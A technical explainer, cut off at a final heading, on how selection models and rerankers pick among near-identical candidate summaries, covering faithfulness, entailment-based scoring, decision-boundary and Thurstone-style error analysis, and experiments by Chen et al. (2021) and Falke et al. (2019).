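# Choosing the best of several near-identical outputs: selection models and their local decision boundaries

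## How a selection model chooses, and why small differences are hard

Generate-then-select produces text in two stages. A generator, today usually a large language model, writes several outputs, called candidates, for the same input, and a selection model (also called a selector or reranker) picks one of them. Researchers have used the method on summaries and translations. With chatbots and coding agents it is called best-of-N, which means sampling N answers, scoring them and keeping the one with the highest score. Every extra sample raises the chance that at least one answer is right, but *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gain depends on the selector picking a right answer.

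Suppose a newspaper reports that a council rejected one plan on Monday and approved another on Tuesday. A summariser produces two candidates, "The council approved a plan on Tuesday" and "The council approved a plan on Monday". Only the first is correct, but both are fluent and on topic. Both days appear in the report, so a program that just checks for words missing from the source would accept both candidates.

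*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argued that a choice like this one needs a model with "more delicate local decision boundaries", and added that classifiers trained on MNLI, a large general dataset, made such choices badly. Whether we should expect this in principle depends on what a selection model computes.

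### Faithfulness

A summary is faithful if its source supports every statement in it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls any stretch of a summary that lacks this support a hallucination, and distinguishes two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. The Monday summary is an example, because the day comes from the report but belongs to the other vote. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not contain, such as "on Thursday" or "by a single vote". Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source do not count as hallucinations.

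A summary can be unfaithful to its source and still be true. One of the paper's examples is a summary that correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, but the article never mentions the year, so the date is an extrinsic hallucination. Such cases were rare. Three annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles from four summarisers. Even for the best system, they found only 26.9% of summaries faithful; 64.1% contained an extrinsic hallucination and 16.9% an intrinsic one, and over 90% of that system's hallucinations were false. Those summarisers are long obsolete and their error rates are no guide to today's models, but the two categories still apply, and a selection model has to detect them in different ways. A word search is enough to catch an extrinsic error like "Thursday", but catching an intrinsic one like "Monday" requires working out from the article which vote happened when.

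### From entailment to a score

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. There are three possible labels. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradicts it if the hypothesis must be false, and is neutral towards it otherwise. This looks like a faithfulness test ready for use: put the source in the place of the premise and the candidate in the place of the hypothesis. The report entails the Tuesday summary. It contradicts the Monday one, at least if both sentences are about the same plan. (A pedant could answer "neutral", since the council might have approved some third plan on Monday. For selection this is harmless, because neither label is entailment.)

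Most NLI classifiers have learned from sentence pairs written by people. The best-known large collection is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI or MultiNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took sentences from ten genres of American English, including government reports, telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. For each sentence, a crowdworker wrote one new sentence that was definitely correct about the same situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples respectively, 433,000 pairs in all. Four more workers labelled each pair in the development and test sets, and the majority label was used.

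The prompt gave the workers no reason to stay close to the premise's wording, and they mostly did not. Only 1.2% of the hypotheses differ from their premise by adding, replacing or shuffling a single word. That figure compares hypotheses with their premises, whereas the council problem involves two nearly identical hypotheses for the same premise. The instructions did not ask for such pairs either. A worker given the council report could write "The council met this week" and "The council has never approved anything" and still be paid.

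A classifier assigns a probability to each of the three labels, and the entailment probability can serve as the candidate's score. Suppose the Tuesday summary gets 0.91 and the Monday summary 0.89. The model fails as a classifier because it would label both as entailed, but it succeeds as a selector because it scores the correct summary, Tuesday's, higher. If the scores were swapped, it would fail at both tasks. Selection is therefore easier than classification in one respect, because it requires only the correct order and not a correct threshold. A model that scores every candidate too high can still choose perfectly.

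Maynez and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT-Large, a pretrained language model, on MNLI. Its entailment probability had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the annotators' faithfulness judgments, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1, a standard measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. They then used the entailment probability to choose among four candidates for each article, one from each summariser. The share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system. This is a real gain for a classifier trained on pairs of single sentences rather than whole articles. It is weak evidence about the council case, though, because the four systems' sentences differed in far more than a day.

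### One at a time or side by side

An entailment classifier of this kind scores each candidate alone. Its input for the Tuesday summary doesn't include the Monday one, so it has no signal that the day is the detail to check. The alternative is to give the model the source and both candidates together and ask which is better, so that it can compare the differing words directly. This takes more computation, since five candidates need five separate scores but form ten pairs, and the verdict may depend on which candidate comes first.

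How much does comparing help? Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers both ways. When it scored answers separately from 0 to 100, it used only about twenty distinct values, and 59.8% of the pairs ended in a tie. Side by side, 3.9% did. Counting a tie as half right, accuracy went from 60.5% to 80.6%. The telling subset is the 3,662 pairs on which the separate scores tied although the reference scores favoured one answer: there the direct comparison returned a verdict 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy. The information was available to the model, and the separate scores had rounded it away. (The 7,000 pairs include 500 that set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, which flatters the totals.)

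Small differences were still hard to judge by comparison. In the same experiment, accuracy rose from 66.3% on the smallest gaps in quality to 94.1% on the largest. A forced choice also produces a winner even when neither output is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports on two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which scored two sets of answers separately. The scores for the two sets did not differ significantly, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. The same models still picked winners when forced to choose, and on many questions with almost no score gap, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. This is not a problem for the council pair, because one candidate is wrong, but it matters when two candidates differ only in style.

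A middle option is to read the whole set of candidate solutions at once and then score each one, as the verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does. It picked correct solutions more reliably than verifiers that scored each candidate in isolation. It was trained to choose correct solutions from a set, a task in which candidates tend to differ by much more than one word.

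### Steep here, flat there

A classifier divides all possible inputs among its labels. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses "decision boundary" for that division, which is equivalent to the everyday sense of the line where one label changes to another. The paper illustrates it with dots of two colours on a sheet of paper, where the true border between the colours is winding. If the collected dots leave gaps, a nearly straight line can separate them well and score well on test dots with the same gaps, yet be wrong in the area around many individual dots. "Local" refers to the area around a dot. Chen and colleagues do not define "delicate", but it probably means that the division has to change within a very short distance.

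Suppose two texts lie at distance d, by any measure, and the selection model's scores for them differ by m. Somewhere between them, the score must change at a rate of at least m/d. If a gap of 0.3 would make the choice safe, reaching that gap takes a rate of at least 0.5 for texts at distance 0.6, and at least 15 for texts at distance 0.02. An upper bound on this rate is called a Lipschitz constant. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) applies this to classifiers in general. If two training examples of different classes lie very close together, any classifier that gets both right must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

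Distances as small as 0.02 are realistic. Many systems represent a text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close two texts are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) inserts "not" into a long sentence about funding that "may be available", and the new embedding has a similarity of 0.98 to the original. A harmless variant that differs by two words and is still affirmative has a similarity of only 0.96, so the negated sentence is closer to the original than the harmless variant is.

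A good selection model's score must change sharply when a small edit changes the meaning, but stay flat when a text is reworded and the meaning is kept. Multiplying every score by a hundred would achieve only the first. "On Tuesday, councillors gave a plan the go-ahead" means the same as the right candidate and should get the same score, though the two share hardly a word. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured the share of distinct words that two texts have in common. Overlap with the original averaged about 0.715 for edits that reversed the meaning and 0.062 for faithful restatements. The paper's explanation is that a negation or a changed quantity inserts or swaps one word and keeps the rest, while a faithful restatement replaces nearly everything. *Focus On Facts* (November 2026) presents a method for training embeddings to handle both cases. It starts from 83,689 short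 texts and pairs each with a rewrite, up to five times as long, that keeps the facts, and with a near-copy that alters one of them. Training pulls the rewrite towards the original and pushes the near-copy away.

A model can be too sensitive to small changes or not sensitive enough. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes both errors in image classifiers. A classifier that is too sensitive changes its output when the correct label has not changed, and one that is not sensitive enough keeps the same output when the correct label has changed. Making a classifier smoother everywhere to fix the first error can cause the second.

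The required shape is still possible. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that when two classes of data are at least 2r apart, some function correctly classifies every data point and everything within r of it, while its rate of change near the data is at most 1/r. So the steepness that the slope argument requires is also sufficient. But training may not find such a function.

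Models may have trouble when small changes to an input change the correct output. Hahn (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, counts how many separate parts of an input could each flip the correct output if changed. Standard classifiers had more trouble with tasks where this number is high. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a stronger result for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, when the inputs are strings of zeros and ones. It covers functions for which no inputs, or too few, keep the same answer whichever single digit is flipped. One example is parity, whether a string has an even number of ones, because flipping any digit changes the answer. These functions occupy such a small region of the space of possible transformers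 that random initialisation almost surely misses it, and for long enough strings training cannot learn them.

This result may not carry over to summaries. A summary with two wrong facts stays unfaithful whichever single word changes, so there are many inputs on which small edits do nothing, and the theorem does not rule out a function of that kind. Hahn also suggests that pretrained models may do well because their internal representations already separate texts that look alike, so a function that changes gradually is enough on top of them. This weakens the slope argument, because for a given m the rate m/d is large only when d is small, and d depends on where the distance is measured. In a representation that tracks who did what on which day, Monday and Tuesday need not be close.

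### How often errors reverse the order

The slope argument treats the score as exact. Real scores contain errors, and a small gap can drown in them. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked out how often that happens when people compare weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. A sample seems a little better on one occasion and a little worse on the next, and the observer picks whichever seems better at the moment. Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, wrote the law out as

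S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ the spreads of their fluctuations, and r the correlation between those fluctuations. The remaining term, x₁₂, is the proportion of judgments in favour of the first sample, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. Thurstone used the law to get from observed proportions to positions. It runs just as well the other way. Give both samples the same spread σ, write δ for the gap S₁ − S₂ and ρ for the correlation, and the law becomes

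chance of the right order = Φ(δ / (σ√(2(1−ρ))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%.

Many selection models give the same text the same score every time, so when one replaces the observer, σ has to describe errors across many similar pairs rather than across repeated judgments of one pair. Thurstone's proportions measure how often judgments agree, because handwriting has no answer key. The selection task does have right answers, and δ is the true score gap, meaning the difference between the right and wrong candidates' scores if those scores contained no error.

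Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.05 and the errors are independent (ρ = 0). If the true gap is 0.3, the formula gives a better than 99.99% chance of choosing the right candidate. If the gap is 0.02, the chance is 61%, not much better than a coin toss. Adding more wrong candidates lowers it further. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* sets out the general calculation. The right candidate wins when its noisy value exceeds all the others, and the probability of this is the product of the chances that each wrong candidate falls below a given value, averaged over the values the right one may take. With one right and four wrong candidates, the same gap of 0.02, and independent errors, the right one wins about 31% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

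Gaps this small occur in practice. Sun and colleagues examined the scores a language model gave to 180 recorded attempts at 36 programming tasks. Each task had five attempts, some of which had passed and some of which had failed. All the scores lay between 0.346 and 0.625. The median gap between a task's best and second-best scores was 0.049, and on 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt gave a passing one on 24 of the 36 tasks. The observed gaps include scoring errors, so they are not values of δ, and the attempts were independent runs, not near-copies.

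The assumption of independent errors is wrong for near-copies. As Thurstone recognized, an observer in a generous mood rates both handwriting samples too high, and an error common to both cannot change their order. Similarly, a model that overrates short sentences, or sentences about local politics, overrates the Monday and Tuesday council summaries alike. With the gap still at 0.02, raising ρ to 0.9 increases the chance of ordering the two correctly from 61% to 81%. In the contest among five, the right candidate's chance rises from 31% to about 58%.

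Landesberg found that 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores lay between prompts and only 26% between answers to the same prompt, which gives an idea of how much candidates for one prompt can have in common. Part of what they share is genuine, because some prompts get better answers overall, so the 74% is not ρ. The reference scores showed much the same split. Thurstone also described a contrast effect that works against the generous mood. A specimen looks worse next to an unusually fine one, which makes the errors negatively correlated and the order less reliable. He expected this effect to be slight when the two specimens are close.

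Near-identity shrinks the gap between candidates, but it also cancels the errors they share. The net effect depends on the size of the gap and on ρ. In the illustration, a gap fifteen times smaller (0.02 instead of 0.3) makes the choice no harder if ρ rises from 0 to about 0.996, but much harder if ρ reaches only 0.9. Theory alone cannot supply either number for candidates that differ in a day, a name or a digit, so it cannot settle how hard the task is.

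The cancelling does not always help, because the formula assumes that δ is positive. Suppose a model consistently leans the wrong way, say towards whichever day the source mentions last, and δ for the council pair is −0.02. It would still pick Tuesday by luck 39% of the time if the errors were independent, but only 19% of the time with ρ at 0.9.

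## Correcting names and numbers in summaries: the 2021 experiment

The phrase about delicate local decision boundaries comes from work by Chen and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Google, who wanted to correct finished summaries by replacing wrong names and numbers. This looked easier than building a better summariser, because only a word or two of a fluent sentence has to change and a corrector can learn from far fewer examples than a summariser needs. The difficulty is picking the right replacement from a set of sentences that are otherwise identical.

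### Why XSum

They worked with XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which each article's introductory sentence serves as its summary and the summariser sees only the rest. A journalist who has given someone's age or first name in the introduction has little reason to repeat it below, so the reference summaries often contain details that the remaining text does not support, and a summariser trained on them learns to add such details. Maynez and colleagues' annotators judged 500 of these references alongside the machine-written summaries. Only 23.1% of the references were faithful, while 73.1% contained an extrinsic hallucination and 7.4% an intrinsic one.

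Chen and colleagues re-examined the same 500 references to count hallucinations involving names or numbers. They found that 35.9% of the references had an extrinsic hallucination in a named entity and 18.2% had one in a number or quantity. Names and numbers were a sensible target for correction. But even if no reference had both, at least 19% had only other kinds of extrinsic hallucination, which swapping names and numbers could not repair.

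### From one summary to a pool

The paper's opening example is an article about Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General of the United Nations. According to the article, the General Assembly re-elected him on 21 June 2011, effective 1 January 2012. BART, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on XSum, wrote that he "was elected for a second term in 2007", a year that appears nowhere in the article.

The repair starts with a program that recognises named entities. It marks the names, dates and quantities in the article and the summary, and labels each by type, such as person, date or sum of money. The procedure then looks for each of the summary's entities in the article. "2007" has no match there, so it is suspect, and the procedure builds variants of the summary by replacing it with dates from the article. The passage quoted in the paper contains two, 21 June 2011 and 1 January 2012, which makes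 three candidates including the original.

The selection model correctly chose 21 June 2011. The variant with 1 January 2012 would have been an intrinsic hallucination, because that is the date the term began, not the date of the vote. The corrected summary reads "in 21 June 2011" because the program replaces the date but not the preposition.

The method finds suspect names and numbers with the same word search that fails on the council summaries, so it can repair extrinsic hallucinations but not intrinsic ones. It can also introduce intrinsic hallucinations, because every wrong replacement comes from the article.

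### Training the selector

To train the selection model, Chen and colleagues needed correct summaries and near-identical wrong ones. They took XSum training examples in which every entity in the reference summary also appears in the article, treated those references as correct, and made wrong versions with the same swapping procedure. The filter checks only entities, so some of the "correct" references may contain other kinds of unsupported statements, but these appear in both versions and so don't make one better than the other.

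The classifier is BART with one extra layer that turns its internal representation into a score between 0 and 1. Write ŷ₊ for the score of the correct summary and ŷ₋ for the score of the altered one. Training minimises

L = L_XE(ŷ₊, 1) + L_XE(ŷ₋, 0) + L_RANK

L_RANK = max(0, ŷ₋ − ŷ₊ + γ)

The first two terms, −ln ŷ₊ and −ln(1 − ŷ₋), are cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They push the correct summary's score towards 1 and the altered one's towards 0. The third term is zero when the correct summary's score exceeds the altered one's by at least the margin γ, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall.

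The third term, a ranking loss, was meant to teach selection, but it probably did little because Chen and colleagues set its margin γ to 0, as their appendix records. If the correct summary scores 0.89 and the altered one 0.91, the ranking term is only 0.02, while the cross-entropy terms add up to about 2.52. If the scores are swapped, the ranking term falls to zero, but the cross-entropy is still about 2.30 and keeps pushing the scores apart. With a margin of 0.3, the ranking term would still have been 0.28 after the swap. So the pressure to separate near-identical summaries came mostly from an ordinary classification loss applied to unusual training pairs.

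Unlike the pools, these pairs contain only entities that occur in the article, even when the entities are wrong. The selection model therefore never had to reject a summary because its date was missing from the source, but it has to do that for "2007".

### What the corrections achieved

Chen and colleagues ran the method on the summaries that BART wrote for the whole XSum test set. For 38.4% of them, the selection model had no alternatives to choose from, either because no entity was suspect or because the article had no other entity of the right type. The model kept the original for 48.3% and changed the remaining 13.3% (1,510 summaries), or about one in five of those where it had a choice.

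Two expert annotators judged 95 of the changed summaries, drawn at random, before and after the change. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% ± 9.6 | 59.5% ± 12.4 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 71.7% ± 11.2 | 9.2% ± 7.3 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 1.7% ± 3.5 | 29.1% ± 11.6 |

The intervals are wide, but the two don't overlap in any row. The share of faithful summaries more than doubled. Extrinsic hallucinations nearly disappeared, while intrinsic hallucinations rose by a little under half as much. This exchange can leave readers worse off, because intrinsic errors are harder to catch.

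A less obvious drawback in the first row is that almost a quarter of the summaries the model changed were already faithful. The gain also applies only to the changed summaries, which make up 13.3% of the test set, so a rise of 35.7 points among them comes to just under five points overall.

The automatic measures changed much less. FEQA turns the names and noun phrases in a summary into questions, has a question-answering model answer them from the article, and counts how often the answers match the summary exactly. On the 1,510 changed summaries, the share of matches rose from 22.5% to 25.6%. The increase is statistically significant but small, because one swapped entity affects only some of the questions about a sentence. The word-overlap score ROUGE-L fell from 38.63 to 36.62 on the changed summaries and from 36.95 to 36.70 on the full test set. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to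 the reference summaries, which are the BBC's introductions. If an introduction contains an unsupported detail and the summariser happens to produce the same one, the match raises the ROUGE score, and removing the detail lowers it.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the selection model worked on summaries by other systems, using the output of four summarisers that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. They used precision and recall to measure how well it identified hallucinated summaries. Precision is the share of flagged summaries that contained a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated summaries that the model flagged.

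| Summariser | Precision | Recall | Hallucinated summaries with a name or number error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 79.9% | 58.4% | 65.5% |
| TCONVS2S | 87.8% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| TRANS2S | 81.8% | 57.4% | 80.2% |
| BERTS2S | 80.5% | 37.8% | 56.9% |

The model's precision is only modestly higher than that of a program that flags every summary. More than 70% of the summaries in this collection contain a hallucination, so such a program would have a precision above 70%, with perfect recall.

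The last column gives a rough ceiling for recall, because the method checks only names and numbers. The model came close to this ceiling on TCONVS2S but reached about two thirds of it on BERTS2S, the only one of the four systems built on a pretrained language model. Chen and colleagues suggest that recall dropped on BERTS2S because pretrained systems make fewer errors with names and numbers. That can't fully explain the drop, since TCONVS2S had only a slightly larger share of such errors and a far higher recall. A pretrained summariser's wrong names may also be more plausible and so harder to reject, but these figures can't confirm it.

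### A wrong choice, or nothing right to choose

Chen and colleagues list three typical mistakes. In the first, BART wrote that Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, had died at the age of 87. The article did not give his age, so the procedure looked for another number and found a 39 that referred to something else, which the selection model chose. Kohl was in fact 87, so the correction replaced a true but unsupported age with an obviously wrong one.

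No selection model could have produced a faithful summary here, because the original age was unsupported and every replacement was bound to be false. The right repair was to delete the age, which the procedure can't do. Keeping "87" would have been the least bad choice, but a model trained to recognise support from the article would not be especially likely to make it. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) puts true but unsupported details in a separate category from false hallucinations. These details matter most for stronger summarisers. Maynez and colleagues found that pretrained models had the highest share of extrinsic hallucinations that were true, and Chen and colleagues found that pretrained models were most affected by the lack of a correct replacement.

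In the second mistake, the pool again lacked a correct candidate. A summariser had called the broadcaster Andrew Marr "one of the most important scientific discoveries". The procedure replaces a person only with another person, so it changed Marr to Venter instead of to a discovery.

Only the third case is clearly a wrong choice. In the original summary, three fugitives had been arrested. This was faithful, because a reader could infer the number from the article even though the word "three" never appears in it. The original was in the pool, but the selection model chose the version with "two" instead.

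These cases call for different remedies. A better selection model would have saved the fugitives but not Kohl. The chance of a correct result is a product:

chance of a right result = chance that the pool contains a right candidate × chance of picking a right one if it does

Chen and colleagues report only that 59.5% of the changed summaries were faithful after correction. The selection model could have chosen perfectly from pools that held a right candidate 59.5% of the time, or chosen right 59.5% of the time from pools that always held one. The original summaries narrow the possibilities a little. Of the 40.5% that were unfaithful after correction, at most 23.8 percentage points had been faithful before. The other 16.7 points or more were unfaithful both before and after, and for these we don't know whether a right candidate was available.

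Separating the two factors requires grading every candidate, not just the winner. In *GRACE*, Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) did this for a system in which several agents write programs to answer a question about a table and a language model picks one of the results. The pool contained a correct answer in 77.6% of 263 selection decisions. When it did, the selector picked a correct one 86.3% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall success rate of 66.9%.

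An 86% hit rate is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the answers in these pools were correct and a random pick would have succeeded in 62.9% of the decisions. The selector gained 4 points out of a possible 14.7, or 27%. Landesberg calls this fraction "recovery", and found it to be 21% when GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers separately and the highest-scoring answer was chosen. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a random pick from the same pools, so their selection model's recovery can't be calculated. If many articles contained only one other date or sum of money, much of the improvement may have required no fine discrimination.

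GRACE's selector could also reject the whole pool, which was the right choice for the Kohl summary, but it rejected only six of the 59 pools that had no correct answer.

### The evidence about MNLI

Chen and colleagues give the need for delicate boundaries as a reason for their design, and cite Gardner and colleagues for the concept. Their only evidence that general training falls short is one sentence reporting their observation that MNLI models "fail to produce satisfactory results". They give no figure for this in the main text or the appendices. The sentence does not name the models or specify whether "fail" means a wrong label or a wrong order, and the previous section showed how much these can differ. They mention earlier work that reranked summaries with entailment models but quote no measurements from it.

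The observation may well be correct, but the experiment does not test the explanation. Chen and colleagues had the pools, a trained selection model and annotators, so they could easily have run an MNLI classifier on the same 95 articles for a direct comparison.

Even a clear win in that comparison would have left the cause uncertain, because the 2021 training data differed from MNLI in several ways. It paired summaries with whole articles, while MNLI pairs single sentences; it came from the same newsroom as the test data; and it contained near-identical pairs with opposite labels. Only the last difference concerns local decision boundaries. To isolate its effect, one would train a second classifier on the same articles, using wrong summaries that differ from the right ones in many words, and see whether it chooses worse. The 2021 results establish only that a model trained on swapped names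 and numbers improved the summaries it changed, and that it still often chose wrongly or had no correct option to choose.

### Generating and selecting since then

Within months of this experiment, Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, trained the summariser itself to distinguish correct summaries from erroneous ones. Their summaries scored higher on a question-answering measure of factuality than those of systems that corrected errors afterwards or reranked candidates with an entailment model.

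Selection survived, but the candidates changed. Instead of editing one summary, a current system typically samples several. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, have a model write twelve summaries, cut them into sentences and put all the sentences into one pool. The final summary is a selection of usually three sentences, in the order in which their content appears in the source. No model rewrites them afterwards. In its general form the selector maximises

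Σ uᵢzᵢ − α Σ Rᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

where zᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the summary and 0 if not, and the second sum runs over pairs of sentences. The value uᵢ combines two scores: how much of the source's content the sentence covers, and how likely it is that the source supports it, according to a fact-checking model called MiniCheck. Rᵢⱼ measures how similar two sentences are, so the second term penalises repetition. The main version in the experiments replaces this penalty with a determinant that serves the same purpose.

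The gains were largest for summaries of several articles. With the summariser PRIMERA, the average MiniCheck score rose from 63.1 to 85.4, but a rise was nearly guaranteed because the selector had used MiniCheck to choose the sentences. The rise in AlignScore from 53.3 to 71.3 is better evidence of improvement because the selector did not use that measure. On single news articles, where BART already scored 91.6 on AlignScore, the gain was 3 points. Annotators preferred the selected summaries in 61 of 100 comparisons and the ordinary ones in 26. Only one annotator judged each comparison.

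Wang and colleagues acknowledge that selection cannot recover what the generator left out. They also report that larger pools help, as one would expect if the pool limits what selection can achieve, but their figures support this less strongly than the researchers suggest. With four summaries, the smallest pool, the results are almost identical to those of ordinary generation, so the gain from four to eight seems to reflect the introduction of selection rather than the size of the pool. Going from eight to twelve is a cleaner test, and it raised PRIMERA's MiniCheck score from 80.5 to 85.4 but BART's on single articles only from 97.6 to 97.7.

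If the pool contained both sentences from the council summaries, the similarity penalty would discourage this system from using both. Coverage would hardly separate them, because both days appear in the report. The choice would therefore depend on MiniCheck's scores for the two sentences, which would require the same fine discrimination that Chen and colleagues needed in 2021. The experiments do not test such cases separately.

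A larger pool also gives the selector more chances to go wrong. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested language models as judges of research agents' work, using sets of one verified run and four to seven flawed alternatives. The judges gave the verified run the highest score less often when it was compared with all the alternatives than when it was compared with one at a time.

Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, argue that picking one candidate discards whatever was useful in the others. They instead have a language model write a new answer from all the candidates. Such a model could in principle leave out Kohl's age even if every candidate gave one, but it could also introduce an error that none of them had.

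Some systems still correct summaries after they are written, now using language models for every step. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system in which one model extracts the claims from a summary. Two others compare each claim with the article, Wikipedia and web search results, and rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the evidence contradicts it. If the average exceeds 0.5, the first model rewrites only the contradicted words. It does not choose from a list of replacements of the same type, so the right replacement need not appear in the article. Wikipedia, for example, could have confirmed that Kohl was 87.

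Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error. It left the 43 faithful summaries unchanged, whereas the 2021 method had damaged some. But it also made few changes to the 57 with errors, whose average factuality score rose only from 67 to 69 out of 100. When a Llama model did the extracting and rewriting, the system made no edits.

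## Ranking summaries with entailment classifiers: what MNLI training leaves out

Chen and colleagues gave no figures for their remark about MNLI models, but Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had already tested the idea quantitatively. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, they used entailment classifiers to choose among several summaries of the same news article, and paid people to label every candidate. Other researchers have since run newer models on the same data, so we can ask whether the early failures came from the training set or from the models.

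### Five summaries per article

Falke and colleagues first checked how often summarisers made mistakes on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Nine crowdworkers judged each sentence of 100 summaries from each of three systems, and a summary counted as incorrect if any sentence in it was. One system got 8% of its summaries wrong. Two newer ones, which reworded the articles more, got 25% and 26% wrong. Many errors came from joining the subject of one clause to the predicate of another. For example, one system summarised an article about a royal birth with "prince george is due to give birth to her second child".

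The classifiers had learned from pairs of single sentences, so the scoring rule works sentence by sentence. A summary S with n sentences, judged against an article D, gets the score

σ(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max N(d, sⱼ), with the maximum taken over all sentences d in D

where N(d, s) is the classifier's probability that article sentence d entails summary sentence s. For each summary sentence, the rule keeps the score from the article sentence that supports it best, and then it averages these scores over the summary. One supporting sentence is enough, but every summary sentence should have one.

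*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule and gives an example of a summary with three sentences whose best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average is 0.67, although the article does not support the third sentence at all. A faithful summary whose sentences each scored 0.6 would rank below it. This problem does not arise between near-copies that differ in only one sentence, because the other sentences add the same amount to both scores and the order depends only on the sentence that differs.

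For the main experiment, Falke's group took 200 articles and five alternative summaries of each, all from one summariser, which keeps a list of its 100 most probable versions as it writes. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries. For the rest, there was nothing to choose because all five were correct or all five were incorrect. Unlike in the 2021 experiment, a correct summary was always available for the 107 articles, so an incorrect result can only mean a wrong choice.

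| Model | Training set | Wrong summary ranked first (107 articles) | Sentence pairs misordered (373 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Summariser's own order | – | 42.1% | – |
| DA | SNLI | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| SSE | MNLI | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | MNLI | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | MNLI | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| People | – | – | 16.1% |

MNLI was modeled on SNLI, a Stanford corpus that uses image captions as premises. BERT was the newest of the five classifiers and the only one that clearly helped. It replaced a wrong summary with a right one for 25 articles and did the reverse for 10, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It achieved 45% of the possible gain over a random pick. Another of the classifiers, DA, did slightly worse than a random pick.

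A second trial used 100 new articles. The fine-tuned BERT was not available for it, so the researchers had ESIM choose among all 100 versions of each summary. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM improved 11 summaries and made 14 worse, a difference far too small to show that it did harm, but it didn't help. It had barely helped on the 107 articles either, and a pool of 100 contained many more false summaries for it to overrate. ESIM was trained on SNLI, so the result is not evidence about MNLI.

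### The Fraser house

Scoring whole summaries mixes several difficulties, so the researchers also extracted 373 simpler cases from the same data. Each case pairs a source sentence with two summary sentences about the same content, one correct and one incorrect. A model fails a case if it gives the incorrect sentence an equal or higher score. BERT failed more than twice as many cases as people did (last column of the table).

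One source sentence reports that the house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife opened for inspection a day after his death. The correct summary sentence says the home was built for the Frasers. The incorrect one reads "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing".

| Model | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 34% | 99% |
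| DA | 86% | 96% |
| SSE | 54% | 99% |
| ESIM | 94% | 96% |
| BERT | 99% | 96% |

All five models failed as classifiers because they gave the absurd sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Only BERT would have selected the correct sentence, which it scored three points higher than the absurd one.

The two Fraser sentences share their first five words and little else. One summariser produced both as alternatives for the same source sentence, and most of the 373 pairs are probably like this. A few are closer to minimal pairs, such as one in which the incorrect sentence differs only in lacking the words "half of". The data are therefore only indirectly relevant to the argument about local decision boundaries. If a model ranks the incorrect Fraser sentence higher, it has missed a large difference in meaning, and we can't attribute the error to the sentences being too close together.

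### Same training set, better models

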